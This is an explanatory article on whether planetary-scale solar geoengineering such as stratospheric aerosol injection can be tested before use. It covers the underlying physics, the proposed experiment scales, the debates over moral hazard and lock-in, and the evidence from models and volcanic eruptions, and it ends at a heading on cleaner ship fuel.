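# Testing Planetary-Scale Geoengineering Before Use, and the Case Against Irreversible Experiments on Earth

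## What planetary intervention means and why testing it is disputed

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the Earth's climate system. Most of the current debate concerns solar geoengineering, a branch that would cool the Earth by reflecting slightly more sunlight back to space. It is also called solar radiation modification or solar radiation management (SRM). In the leading proposal, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), aircraft would release reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere, the stable layer of air above the weather. Nobody has done this on a scale that could change the climate, and researchers disagree about whether they could find out what it would do without, in effect, deploying it.

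### The Earth's energy balance

Sunlight delivers about 340 watts to each square metre of the Earth, averaged over the whole globe, day and night. Clouds, ice, air and ground reflect roughly 30% of that. The planet absorbs the remaining 240 watts or so and, when its temperature is steady, loses the same amount as infrared radiation. If S is the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun (1,361 watts per square metre) and α is the fraction reflected, the average absorbed per square metre is S(1 − α)/4. We divide by 4 because a sphere has four times the area of the disc of sunlight it intercepts.

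Climate scientists call a change in this balance a radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre (W/m²). Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the outgoing infrared, and doubling its concentration adds about 4 W/m². The surface then warms until outgoing radiation rises enough to restore the balance. This requires about 3°C of warming, or about 0.75°C for each W/m². The oceans absorb heat slowly, so the surface reaches its full warming long after the forcing begins.

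Solar geoengineering would reduce the amount of sunlight the Earth absorbs. To cancel a forcing of 4 W/m², the Earth would have to reflect a little over 31% of sunlight instead of 30%. Much of the idea's appeal comes from how small that change is. In *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies*, Blackstock, Battisti and colleagues (2009) expected such a change to cool the globe within a year and estimated the direct cost of several schemes at about $30 billion a year.

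The warming and cooling cancel only in the global average, though. Greenhouse gases trap heat at night and through the polar winter, when there is no sunlight to reflect, so a planet with both forcings has a different climate from a planet with neither. Rainfall can change even where the average temperature does not. The carbon dioxide also stays in the air and continues to acidify the sea. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* says the method could mask future warming without addressing its causes.

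### From sulphur dioxide to sunlight reflected

Sulphur dioxide gas reflects almost no visible light. In the stratosphere, it reacts over some weeks with other trace gases and water vapour to form sulphuric acid vapour. The acid soon condenses with water, forming new droplets or adding to existing ones, and the droplets then collide and merge.

How much sunlight the droplets reflect, and for how long, depends heavily on their size. The light scattered per gram rises with the cube of a droplet's diameter while the droplet is small compared with the wavelength of light, but falls with further growth once the droplet is large. Blackstock and colleagues put the most efficient radius at around 0.1 micrometres. Fresh sulphur released among existing droplets tends to make them grow past that size, so each tonne reflects less light and falls out sooner. Doubling the sulphur therefore produces less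 than twice the cooling. The same group found that the mixture of sizes a deliberate release would produce was poorly understood, even for sulphuric acid, the best-studied candidate.

Stratospheric winds carry a cloud of droplets around its band of latitude within weeks. A much slower circulation, rising in the tropics and sinking towards the poles, spreads it north and south over months. No rain falls at that height to wash the droplets out. According to Ocean Visions' *State of Approach*, they can stay up for a year or more before they reach the lower atmosphere, where settling and rain remove them. Most of a single injection is gone after about two years.

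A country that injected sulphur to cool itself would also cool its neighbours, and it would have to continue the injection flights for as long as it wanted the effect. If the flights stopped permanently after masking a large amount of warming, that warming would arrive rapidly, which is known as termination shock.

The idea of putting sulphur in the stratosphere came from large volcanic eruptions, which do the same. Alternatives include manufactured particles of materials such as alumina, calcite or titanium dioxide. Manufacturers could choose the particles' size, but fine powders stick together, and someone would have to work out how to disperse them 20 km up.

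### Other ways to intervene

Marine cloud brightening would spray fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean. Water condenses on the salt, giving the cloud more and smaller droplets, so it reflects more light. Ship exhaust already brightens clouds by accident, leaving streaks along shipping routes. The cooling would be regional, and its size would depend on how the surrounding clouds react. The University of Exeter, announcing the Royal Society's findings, described stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) as better understood and more feasible to scale up than marine cloud brightening.

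Ocean fertilisation is a different kind of intervention because it would address the cause of warming. Adding iron to parts of the sea where it is scarce makes plankton grow. The plankton take up carbon, and some of it sinks when they die. Blackstock and colleagues set this method aside as an emergency response because it would take several decades to have a substantial effect.

Space sunshades would sit between the Earth and the Sun, most likely near the point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth where the gravity of the two bodies lets an object keep pace with the Earth's orbit. They would dim sunlight without adding anything to the air, but would require launching and maintaining an enormous mass of material. They play little part in the current debate about testing.

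### From a kilogram to a million tonnes

People who argue about "testing geoengineering" often mean very different things by it. Keith, Duren and MacMartin (2014) tried to make the differences explicit in *Field experiments on solar geoengineering* by asking experimentalists at a Harvard workshop to propose field studies with areas, durations and quantities. The first three rows below give their figures for the stratosphere. The last row is extrapolated from the third.

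| Activity | Sulphur released | Forcing | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small process experiment | under 1 kg | 0.01–0.1 W/m² over 10 km² | four runs of a week |
| Large process experiment ("scaling test") | about 500 tonnes | 0.2 W/m² over 1 million km² | six months |
| Climate-response test | 1 million tonnes a year | 0.5 W/m² over the whole Earth | ten years |
| Deployment against a doubling of CO₂ | at least 8 million tonnes a year | about 4 W/m² over the whole Earth | decades or longer |

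A process experiment examines particles, clouds or equipment, and is too small to change the climate measurably. A balloon might release a puff of sulphate and fly back through it several times to test whether the droplets merge as models predict and how they affect ozone. Such work can matter for large-scale forecasts because global climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes tens of kilometres wide and approximate what happens inside each one. Keith and colleagues think most of the uncertainty about how ozone would respond to a new kind of particle lies at that small scale. They note that the smallest releases would disturb the Earth's energy balance less than a single airliner flight.

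The 500-tonne version would need about five aircraft. Its forcing, averaged over the globe, would be roughly 0.0004 W/m², too small to detect in any temperature record. One open-ocean proposal for clouds involves a much larger local forcing of 50 to 100 W/m², but only over 40,000 km² and for a few weeks at a time. *Marine cloud brightening* describes earlier trials confined to about 100 by 100 km. Comparing such different experiments requires multiplying each one's forcing by its area and duration.

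A climate-response test is an intervention large enough for its effect on the climate to be measured. The version in the table adds up to about 8 × 10²² joules, more than thirty billion times the balloon's total of about 2.4 × 10¹². Its forcing of 0.5 W/m² would eventually cool the planet by a little under 0.4°C, but by less than that within ten years. Keith and colleagues allow that a global forcing closer to 0.1 W/m², held for a decade, might be enough.

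By simple proportion, offsetting a full doubling of carbon dioxide would take eight times as much sulphur as the response test, and more once the droplets grow larger. A cautious programme might aim to offset only 1 W/m², which would take two or three times as much as the test. Blackstock and colleagues had earlier divided the work into laboratory and computer research, field experiments and monitored deployment, and also allowed that deployment could begin at a low level and rise gradually. The response test is many orders of magnitude larger than the balloon experiment but close in scale to a modest deployment.

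### The two claims

Supporters of testing argue that emission cuts alone may not keep warming within tolerable limits, and that some government may one day use SAI whether or not anyone understands it. Discovering a serious side effect would be worst after the world had come to depend on the cooling. They therefore want research to scale up in steps, each conditional on the last, with a trial large enough to measure but small enough to stop before anyone relies on the method. Blackstock and colleagues compared this sequence to drug development and held that only direct empirical testing could establish beyond dispute that a method works. Keith and colleagues see a response test as a way to find unexpected problems before they grow big enough to cause damage. They would attempt one only if smaller experiments had gone well and some form of international governance was in place. GAO's *Science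 & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, is more modest but also concludes that more research and field testing would improve understanding of the effects.

Opponents argue that the final stage of testing would already be deployment, so nobody can fully test the intervention before using it. A balloon experiment cannot show what would happen to the monsoon. A test that could show this would alter the monsoon for the people who live under it, most of whom would have had no say. There is also no second Earth to leave untreated for comparison. Blackstock and colleagues conceded that their analogy with medicine is limited because climate research has no equivalent of animal trials and no group of patients, so many of medicine's statistical tools for managing risk do not apply. Some harms, particularly in large ecosystems, might become apparent only long after the intervention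 begins. Grounding the aircraft would end the injection but might not restore what had changed. An effect is irreversible here if nobody can undo it on a timescale that matters to those it harms, even if the intervention itself can stop.

Few people on either side think a one-kilogram release would endanger the climate or settle how the climate would respond. Keith and colleagues themselves write that a response test "may not be meaningfully distinct from a gradual deployment". The two sides disagree about what follows from this. A gradual deployment with an agreed stopping point would deserve to be called a test if observers could read the result within a few years and if stopping roughly restored earlier conditions. Otherwise it would be a gamble, even if its effects were measured.

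### Why the question is pressing in 2026

In October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme called exceeding 1.5°C of warming, the lower limit in the Paris Agreement, "imminent and unavoidable". Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even on the most favourable path, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century before declining. That path requires global emissions to fall 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Current national pledges, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 5–8% and 11–15% by those dates. One possible response to a temporary peak is to lower it with a temporary layer of aerosol, but how long the layer would be needed depends on the emissions cuts and carbon removal that are supposed to bring temperatures back down.

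SRM has also attracted funding. Poulin (2026), in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, reports that in October 2025 the US-Israeli start-up Stardust Solutions announced $60 million for outdoor SAI experiments, and that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £57 million to a research programme that allows a few small outdoor trials. Chalmin, in *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, written for a campaign that opposes the technology, estimates that total SRM funding almost tripled in 2025. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, sees states and companies increasingly seeking a strategic advantage while governance lags behind.

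Researchers have run only a few outdoor experiments so far, according to GAO. One company, Make Sunsets, told US regulators in 2025 that its balloons had released about 0.1 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. One year of the response test in the table would use about twenty million times as much.

The mood among researchers has changed quickly. A few years ago, hundreds of them signed a call to end public funding for research on solar geoengineering. According to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik in October 2026 for a summit on deliberate intervention in the climate, but they remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026) wrote beforehand in *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026* that the organisers, a philanthropic programme called Advanced Research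 for Climate Emergencies, hoped the meeting would help the field agree on a shared agenda.

The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), which co-hosted a session there, was uneasy afterwards. Its *Big ambitions, bigger questions* describes pressure from some participants to move faster with fewer constraints. The organisers had offered travel funding to people from the Global South, but DSG found that only a small share of attendees came from there or from other climate-vulnerable communities.

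## The argument that a test must come before any use

Two short articles from 2010 contain most of the case for testing. Keith, Parson and Morgan (2010), in *Research on global sun block needed now*, urged governments to start studying solar geoengineering before a rogue state acted alone. Caldeira and Keith (2010), in *The Need for Climate Engineering Research*, asked the US government to fund a programme that would move from computer models to outdoor experiments and then, if the results justified it, to a system ready for use. Their combined reasoning runs roughly as follows:

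1. Climate change could do severe harm faster than emission cuts could prevent it.
2. Some government may therefore one day want to cool the planet deliberately.
3. Nobody can work out all the effects of doing so from theory alone.
4. A first use during an emergency would be worse informed, and so more dangerous, than a test planned in advance.
5. Testing should therefore start early, before anyone needs the results.

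Someone could accept the first four statements and still reject the conclusion, because testing itself might do harm, for example by weakening emission cuts or making deployment hard to refuse later. The conclusion also doesn't specify how large the test should be.

### Whether anyone would need to cool the planet

Blackstock and colleagues defined a climate emergency as severe harm that arrives too fast for even immediate emission cuts to avert much of it. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that aggressive cuts would take several decades to start lowering its concentration. They relied on an assessment that the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was 2–4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed that range to 2.5–4°C, without ruling out greater warming. Few people on either side of the dispute doubt that severe harm is possible.

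It is less certain that reflecting sunlight would help in whichever emergency came. Caldeira and Keith gave the examples of widespread, sustained crop failures across the tropics and the collapse of large parts of Greenland's ice into the ocean. Reflecting sunlight could lower summer temperatures in the tropics within a year or so, though it might also reduce the rain. Ice already sliding into a warm sea would probably respond much less. Blackstock and colleagues themselves warned that reflecting sunlight might not work in some kinds of emergency.

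A government might want to try anyway, because the method looks cheap. Caldeira and Keith estimated that a few grams of sulphate in the stratosphere could offset the forcing of a tonne of carbon dioxide, and that offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost around $10 billion a year, excluding monitoring and compensation. In the University of Calgary's *Climate change experts argue for international geoengineering effort* (2010), Keith warned that such a low price makes a single group more likely to act alone. The demand doesn't depend on a sudden catastrophe, either. Keith (2017), in *Toward a Responsible Solar Geoengineering Research Program*, argued that emission cuts alone could not keep warming below 1.5°C with high confidence, but that cuts and solar geoengineering together could.

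Some opponents argue that if nobody should ever cool the planet this way, nobody needs to find out how well it works. Several reasons for opposing its use do not depend on anything a test could measure. Blackstock and colleagues listed two: countries may come into conflict over who chooses the best climate, and many people believe humans should not deliberately modify the climate at all. A successful test would answer neither objection and might well strengthen the first. An essay published by Dialogue Earth asks under what future scenario anyone could imagine full-scale deployment, given the problems of finance, ethics and geopolitics.

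Supporters of testing reply that one country's refusal to test does not stop others from testing. According to Mongabay's *Scientists call for research on geoengineering scheme to block sunlight* (2010), Keith, Parson and Morgan feared that without joint research, nations would experiment separately and one would eventually begin geoengineering without the others' consent. In a later commentary, quoted in UCLA Law's *Parson Publishes Commentary in Leading Scientific Journal on Solar Geoengineering*, Parson argued that suppressing research would probably make the harms opponents fear more likely, and that precaution "cannot selectively target risks from one climate response" while ignoring the risks of other responses.

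This reply is a good answer to the idea that ignorance will keep everyone safe, but a test would also teach the rogue state. The 2010 proposal was to make all results public, and a government that would have hesitated to release untried particles might go ahead once others had shown how. Published research would restrain such a government only if the results were discouraging or if better-informed neighbours could stop it. An effective ban, which supporters of an international Non-Use Agreement hope to achieve, would remove much of the need to prepare for deployment by others, but no such ban exists.

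### What theory leaves unknown

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C in less than a year, so no experiment is needed to show that sulphur in the stratosphere has a cooling effect. Its effect on rainfall is a harder problem. Caldeira and Keith noted that the Ganges and the Amazon had their lowest recorded flows after the eruption, and they expected a world cooled in this way to have less rain and possibly altered monsoons.

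Opponents often agree that theory is inadequate, but they see this as a reason to fear a large test. The Dialogue Earth essay argues that climate models are so poor at simulating regional rainfall that nobody should expect research to reveal the full risks. If scientists cannot predict how the monsoon would respond to deployment, they also cannot predict how it would respond to a large test.

The 2010 articles differ on what kind of experiment would help. Keith, Parson and Morgan proposed releasing what the Calgary press release called "tonnes - not megatonnes" of aerosol. Releases that small would not show how the monsoon would respond. The second phase of Caldeira and Keith's plan would begin with small process experiments and might end with tests large enough to have "barely detectable climate effects" and reveal unexpected problems, yet small enough to limit the risk. Concerns about emergency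 use are mostly about how the climate would respond, so only tests of this larger size address them directly. The argument for testing first therefore requires larger experiments than most of its supporters ask for.

### A planned test compared with emergency use

Caldeira and Keith wrote that if an emergency arose, "it would be reckless to only then begin SRM field tests". A government in the middle of a famine would want a lot of cooling at once, so it would skip the small steps at which a fault might show up before it did much harm. It would have little time to build satellites and other instruments, or to record conditions beforehand. The climate would also have already moved away from the one scientists know best. A planned test would avoid most of these handicaps.

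Climate modellers have studied what else would be lost by acting late. Pflüger, Wieners and colleagues (2024), in *Flawed Emergency Intervention*, used a global climate model to compare three scenarios with very high emissions this century. In one, nobody intervened. In another, stratospheric aerosols held warming at 1.5°C from 2020 onwards. In the third, the world waited until 2080 and then used aerosols to bring warming abruptly back down to 1.5°C.

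The surface cooled quickly even after the long delay, but by 2100 the deep ocean in the late-intervention run was still as warm as in the run without aerosols, and that heat would keep contributing to sea-level rise. The Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth, lost roughly half its strength without intervention. Starting aerosols early greatly reduced this decline, while starting them late stopped further weakening but did not clearly restore the heat the circulation carries north.

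The lasting damage was in the North Atlantic, where cold, salty surface water normally sinks in winter. Without intervention, the sinking stopped around 2050 to the west of Greenland's southern tip and around 2060 to the east. Early intervention kept the water sinking in the east and delayed the western shutdown by about a decade. Late intervention did not restart the sinking in either region, except for a single year in the east. Pflüger and colleagues think salt is the main reason. As fresh water accumulates, the surface water becomes lighter and sinks less. The weakened currents then bring less salt from the south, which makes the surface even fresher. Cooling makes water denser, but each further degree adds less density than the one before, so the cooling could not make up for the missing salt.

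These were deliberately extreme scenarios. The late run covers only about twenty years after the intervention, so the ocean might recover later, and other models may have a more stable North Atlantic. A shorter delay does much less harm. Brody, Visioni and colleagues (2024), in *Kicking the Can Down the Road*, compared a start in 2035 with a start in 2045, under middling emissions and with the same temperature target. (They estimated the 2035 case by interpolating between two other sets of simulations.)

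| Outcome | Effect of starting in 2045 instead of 2035 |
|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide needed each year | about 20% more, even after temperatures had converged |
| Surface temperature, rainfall and Arctic summer sea ice | mostly similar by 2055–2069 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | no significant difference by the end |
| Carbon in northern soils | at least 450 million tonnes lost from thawed permafrost and not recovered |
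| Antarctic ozone | lowest point at about the 2035 level instead of the 2025 level |

The later start needs more sulphur because the ocean has absorbed extra heat by then. A warmer deep ocean draws less heat down from the surface, so the aerosols have to reflect more sunlight to hold the surface at the same temperature. The permafrost loss is permanent on any timescale that matters here, but it amounts to only about two weeks of the world's current fossil-fuel emissions. The wait helps Antarctic ozone, because chlorine and bromine from banned chemicals have ten more years to decline before the aerosols arrive.

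Both groups measured the effects of late deployment, but a late test matters only if it postpones a deployment that turns out to be needed. Suppose a government decided in 2035 that it wanted to cool the planet, but insisted on a ten-year test first. Judging roughly from Brody and colleagues' comparison, the delay would mean a fifth more sulphur each year, some lost carbon and ten years of extra warmth. Many people would accept that to avoid deploying an untested method. The argument for testing before cooling is needed is strongest for a sudden emergency, when ten years might be far too long to wait.

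The ocean results also weaken the case for holding solar geoengineering in reserve for emergencies. Pflüger and colleagues concluded that preventing changes in the ocean is more feasible than reversing them. If so, waiting for an emergency is a poor plan even with a well-tested method, and the sensible choices are deeper emission cuts now, early deployment, or both. A programme that began as insurance could become an argument for using the method soon, which is one of the outcomes opponents of testing fear.

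### Whether testing would weaken emission cuts

Many opponents worry that people will try less hard to cut emissions if they think reflecting sunlight can rescue them. This effect is called mitigation deterrence, or often moral hazard, by analogy with a homeowner who takes less care about fire after buying insurance. Caldeira and Keith answered that seat belts and airbags have saved many lives even if they led some people to drive a little faster. Keith, Parson and Morgan added that if the method proves unworkable, finding out early leaves less time for false hope.

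Experiments so far give little sign that learning about solar geoengineering makes ordinary people care less about emissions. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports one of the more careful experiments, with 2,284 Americans. Some participants read about solar geoengineering, some about ordinary climate policy and some about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to disguise the study's purpose. Participants could then give money they had earned in the experiment to climate charities, click on petitions, and state their support for a carbon tax and their plans to reduce their own emissions. The text on solar geoengineering made no significant difference, and the statistical tests gave evidence against any effect of meaningful size.

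Other studies mostly agree. Merk and Wagner (2023) showed posts to about 340,000 Facebook users and found little effect in either direction on support for an environmental group, except with extreme messengers and wording. The researchers counted "likes" and newsletter sign-ups. Some posts dismissed geoengineering as "Big Oil's latest excuse", while others recommended it as part of a sensible mix (Anthropocene Magazine, *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?*, 2024). Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging About Solar Geoengineering Does Not Reduce Average Support*, found no drop in average support for emission cuts. Cherry and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd-out climate change mitigation*, found that information about solar geoengineering raised support for an American carbon tax.

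Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite an exception, an earlier American experiment in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for mitigation by an amount that varied with the description. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* also describes a displacement effect when researchers presented the method as a "great solution" that needed little else, but none when they presented it as a risky complement to emission cuts. That difference matters for testing because a successful response test would be strong publicity for the method. Researchers have measured how people react to a few paragraphs or a post, but not how they react to a visible, apparently successful intervention.

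Individuals' attitudes are also weak evidence of what companies and governments will do, because an oil company that can persuade a finance ministry does not need to persuade the average citizen. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, an essay on the economist Gernot Wagner's website, calls the crowding-out of emission cuts "clearly real" and predicts that vested interests will use geoengineering as another excuse for doing too little.

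The nearest thing to evidence about governments comes from Britain. Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, point out that the British government received a full scientific report on geoengineering in 2009 and funded three research projects, and that over the following decade Britain cut emissions significantly and became the first major economy to put a net-zero target into law. A country can therefore do modest research and still cut emissions. But we don't know whether Britain would have cut them faster without the research, and the projects never gave ministers a working alternative to rely on.

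Blackstock and colleagues thought the effect on climate policy would depend largely on what the research found. Severe or unpredictable side effects would make the method a poor excuse for delay, while mild ones would make it more tempting. That seems right, so the evidence on small research programmes is much less reassuring about a ten-year test involving millions of tonnes of sulphur than about programmes of their own size.

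### Whether a test would lead to use

Research can also create pressure to use what it produces, because engineers, companies and officials acquire jobs and reputations that depend on the project continuing. In discussing carbon removal, Caldeira and Keith observed that government agencies typically become advocates for technologies they fund. For solar geoengineering, they wanted separate organisations to develop the equipment and to assess its environmental effects, with one team trying to make each approach work and another trying to show that it could not.

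Critics doubt that such safeguards would last. Prakash Kashwan, a political scientist, warned in a New York Times article excerpted in Climate Social Science Network's *Should We Block the Sun?* (2021) that protections for poorer countries could fall away once research began, because the scientists who add the cautionary notes do not control the political process. Hamilton, in *Geoengineering*, made a related objection to Parson and Keith's later proposal to regulate experiments by the size of their forcing, arguing that it treated physical effects on the environment as the only relevant risks. An experiment with no measurable effect on the climate can still change what governments regard as normal.

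So far, outdoor research has stalled more often than it has accelerated. Scientists tested ocean iron fertilisation at sea, and Bodansky and Parker argue that the results reduced the temptation to rely on it. In 2010, Caldeira and Keith described that research as largely dormant. Winsberg (2020) reports in *A modest defense of scientific research into geoengineering strategies* that researchers at the University of Bristol put a solar geoengineering experiment on hold in 2011, partly because environmental groups objected, and that nobody has revived it. Keith, Parson and Morgan had asked for an international budget rising from $10 million to $1 billion a year by the end of 2020, but funding fell far short. The Salata Institute (2024), at Harvard, reports that support declines as the proposed intervention grows, with indoor research causing little controversy and large outdoor experiments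 meeting wide opposition.

These cases are good evidence that laboratory research does not automatically lead to deployment, but weaker evidence about what happens later. Public researchers with modest grants can abandon a project more easily than a well-funded company like Stardust. A response test would add a physical reason to continue, because ending it would bring back whatever warming the aerosols had masked. Even a disappointing result would leave some people with an interest in keeping the aircraft flying.

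### The long-run argument

A broader argument for learning to steer the climate is about long-term survival and has little to do with this century's emissions. A species that survives long enough will face volcanic winters, asteroid impacts, ice ages and eventually a brighter Sun. One of these may wipe it out if it never learns how its planet responds to deliberate changes.

The proposal by Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Should we geoengineer larger ice caps?*, is an unusually concrete example. He would use solar geoengineering for a thousand years or more to enlarge the polar ice, after which the ice itself would keep the planet cool. The idea depends on hysteresis, which means that the climate's state depends on its history as well as on the present forcing. Ice reflects sunlight, so a planet with large ice caps absorbs less heat and tends to keep them. In the simple model Haqq-Misra uses, the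 same amount of sunlight and greenhouse gas can support more than one stable climate:

| State | Global temperature compared with today |
|---|---|
| Ice-free | 4–8°C warmer, or more |
| Small ice caps | today's climate |
| Large ice caps, reaching as far as about 30° latitude | up to about 10°C colder |
| Ice-covered | 40°C colder, or more |

By the energy balance described earlier, extra ice that raised the fraction of sunlight reflected from 30% to 32% would reduce absorbed sunlight by about 7 W/m² and keep the Earth roughly 5°C cooler. Once the ice had grown, the injections could end without a termination shock. Haqq-Misra argues that such a planet would be better protected against runaway warming as the Sun brightens. He acknowledges that whole populations would have to move, farming regions would shift, and a failure partway through could cause the rapid warming the programme was meant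 to prevent. He offers the idea mainly to make people consider which climate they would prefer in the long run, whether or not anyone attempts the plan.

Nobody could test this proposal in advance. Natural ice sheets take 6,000 to 10,000 years to respond to changes in the Earth's orbit, so a ten-year trial would reveal almost nothing about whether the larger caps would be stable. The result is also meant to be irreversible. A colder Earth would probably be closer to the point at which ice spreads to the equator, so it would be better protected from heat but more vulnerable to sudden cooling.

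A test of stratospheric aerosols would do little to prepare for the other threats on the list. Volcanic winters, impact winters and ice ages all make the planet too cold, and solar geoengineering would cool it further. Survivors would need stored food and perhaps a way to warm the air; Haqq-Misra mentions a suggestion to keep coal in reserve against the next ice age. A response test would still improve knowledge of how the climate reacts to a known change in sunlight, which might help with deliberate warming or cooling, but that is a modest benefit for such a large experiment.

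Timing is a bigger problem. The Sun brightens by about 1% every hundred million years, so it would take well over a hundred million years to add as much forcing as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, puts the end of Earth's present habitability a billion years away and imagines engineering projects that could extend it enormously. Waiting a few centuries for better science would use up almost none of that time.

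A mistake could also do more harm if humanity has a long future ahead of it. In *Geo-engineering Gone Awry*, Ćirković and Cathcart suggest that some alien civilisations may have destroyed themselves through planetary engineering they did not understand, which would help explain why we see no sign of them. Their main example, a probe that sinks to the Earth's core inside a mass of liquid iron, is far-fetched and has no bearing on aerosols. Their general claim that the extinction risks humans create for themselves heavily outweigh the natural ones is sounder. If that is right, concern for the distant future is a reason to keep the ability to intervene while avoiding early experiments that could do permanent damage. The case for testing within the next few decades has to rest on the warming expected in those decades.

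## What models, eruptions and small experiments can show

Scientists can learn a good deal about solar geoengineering without changing the climate by simulating it, studying volcanoes that have put sulphur into the stratosphere, and running experiments too small to affect the weather. These methods are good at showing that the planet would cool, but much worse at showing how much sulphur that would take or who would get less rain.

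### Climate models

A climate model calculates motion, heat and radiation in a grid of boxes, in short time steps. It approximates clouds, aircraft plumes and anything else smaller than a box, and modellers adjust these approximations to fit observations. The simplest simulations of solar geoengineering just dim the Sun. More detailed ones release sulphur dioxide into the simulated stratosphere and calculate how it forms droplets, how the droplets grow and where the winds take them.

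Unlike a real test, a simulation lets researchers run the same century twice, with and without the intervention. They can also repeat each run from slightly different starting weather and average the results. Averaging removes most of the internal variability, which is the climate's own fluctuations, such as El Niño. In the real world, these fluctuations would hide the effect of a small intervention.

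A result may still depend on one model's approximations, so since 2011 groups around the world have run identical experiments under the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project. In the simplest experiment, about a dozen groups abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide in their models and dimmed the Sun enough to offset the warming. The global average temperature stayed close to its starting value, with the tropics slightly cooler and the Arctic slightly warmer, but global rainfall fell by 4 to 5%. Sunlight mostly warms the surface, where it evaporates water, while extra carbon dioxide reduces the heat that the air loses to space. Dimming the Sun to offset carbon dioxide can therefore slow the water cycle even if the average temperature doesn't change.

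Model results differ more when modellers simulate injecting sulphur than when they simulate dimming the Sun. Published estimates of the sulphur dioxide needed for 1°C of cooling range from about 8 to 16 million tonnes a year. Keith and colleagues assume more cooling per tonne in their proposed climate-response test, perhaps partly because small injections keep the droplets small. Their figures imply that a little over 5 million tonnes a year would eventually give 1°C of cooling. Projections of regional rainfall vary even more.

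The spread between models is also a poor guide to how wrong they might all be, because modelling groups share code and assumptions, and a process nobody has observed will be missing from every model. SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments*, an overview by a non-profit information service, calls models powerful but "idealised, imperfect representations of the real climate" and argues that they need grounding in real-world observations. Most of those observations for the stratosphere come from volcanic eruptions.

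### What Pinatubo showed

In June 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. A satellite tracked the droplets that formed as they spread around the planet. The Earth cooled by roughly 0.5°C in 1992, then warmed again as the droplets fell out of the stratosphere. Within months of the eruption, James Hansen's group at NASA had used a climate model to forecast cooling of about that size.

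The summer monsoon over Asia was much weaker in 1992, in keeping with the low river flows that Caldeira and Keith noted. But an El Niño was also under way, and El Niño tends to weaken the Indian monsoon by itself, so researchers can't separate the two effects from one eruption alone.

Instruments also recorded a loss of ozone after Pinatubo. Sulphuric acid droplets destroy ozone indirectly, by providing surfaces on which nitrogen compounds turn into nitric acid. That leaves less nitrogen available to bind chlorine in harmless forms, so more of the chlorine stays in forms that attack ozone. Most of this chlorine came from industrial chemicals that governments have since banned, and the amount is slowly declining. The same cloud would therefore do less damage in 2050 than it did in 1991, which makes Pinatubo better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of any future loss.

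Two later eruptions, Kasatochi in Alaska in 2008 and Sarychev in the Kuril Islands north of Japan in 2009, released too little sulphur for anyone to detect their effect on the climate. If cooling were proportional to sulphur, Sarychev would have lowered the global temperature by about 0.05°C in 2009, but ordinary variation from one year to the next is often 0.1°C or more.

| Release | Sulphur dioxide | Global cooling |
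|---|---|---|
| Kasatochi, 2008 | 1.5 million tonnes at once | lost in the noise |
| Sarychev, 2009 | about 2 million tonnes at once | lost in the noise |
| Pinatubo, 1991 | about 20 million tonnes at once | about 0.5°C the following year |
| Proposed climate-response test | 2 million tonnes a year for ten years | eventually a little under 0.4°C if continued |

The test would release a million tonnes of sulphur a year, or two million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, since the gas weighs twice as much as the sulphur in it. That is about as much each year as the Sarychev eruption released. The total over the decade would be about what Pinatubo released in a day.

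### Why a pulse differs from a sustained layer

Pinatubo's forcing peaked at about 3 W/m². At 0.75°C of cooling per W/m², a layer of droplets that thick would eventually have cooled the planet by more than 2°C if it had stayed in place. The actual cooling was less than a quarter of that, because the ocean loses heat slowly and most of the droplets were gone before it could adjust. An eruption therefore shows only the early part of the climate's response.

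The pattern of change probably also differs between a sudden pulse and a steady layer. Land cools faster than the sea, and summer monsoons depend partly on land being warmer than the ocean around it. A sudden pulse reduces that contrast sharply, so it may exaggerate the loss of monsoon rain compared with a steady layer of the same thickness, which gives the ocean time to cool too. But simulations of adding 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, equal to a Pinatubo every four years, have still produced less summer rain over Africa and Asia, in regions that supply food and water to more than two billion people.

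Droplets also absorb some infrared radiation and warm the stratosphere around them. After an eruption, this warming lasts a year or two. A permanent layer would sustain it, affecting winds and water vapour in ways that the warming after recent eruptions was too brief to show.

Better instruments could help scientists learn more from the next eruption. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for some of this work. *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026) describes a Bristol team building drones to fly through volcanic plumes and measure how the particles interact with the air. Another team is holding focus groups with people who live below active volcanoes in the Philippines to learn how changes in local weather affected them. Neither project requires anyone to release anything, but scientists cannot choose when a volcano erupts or make it continue for ten years.

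### Cleaner ship fuel

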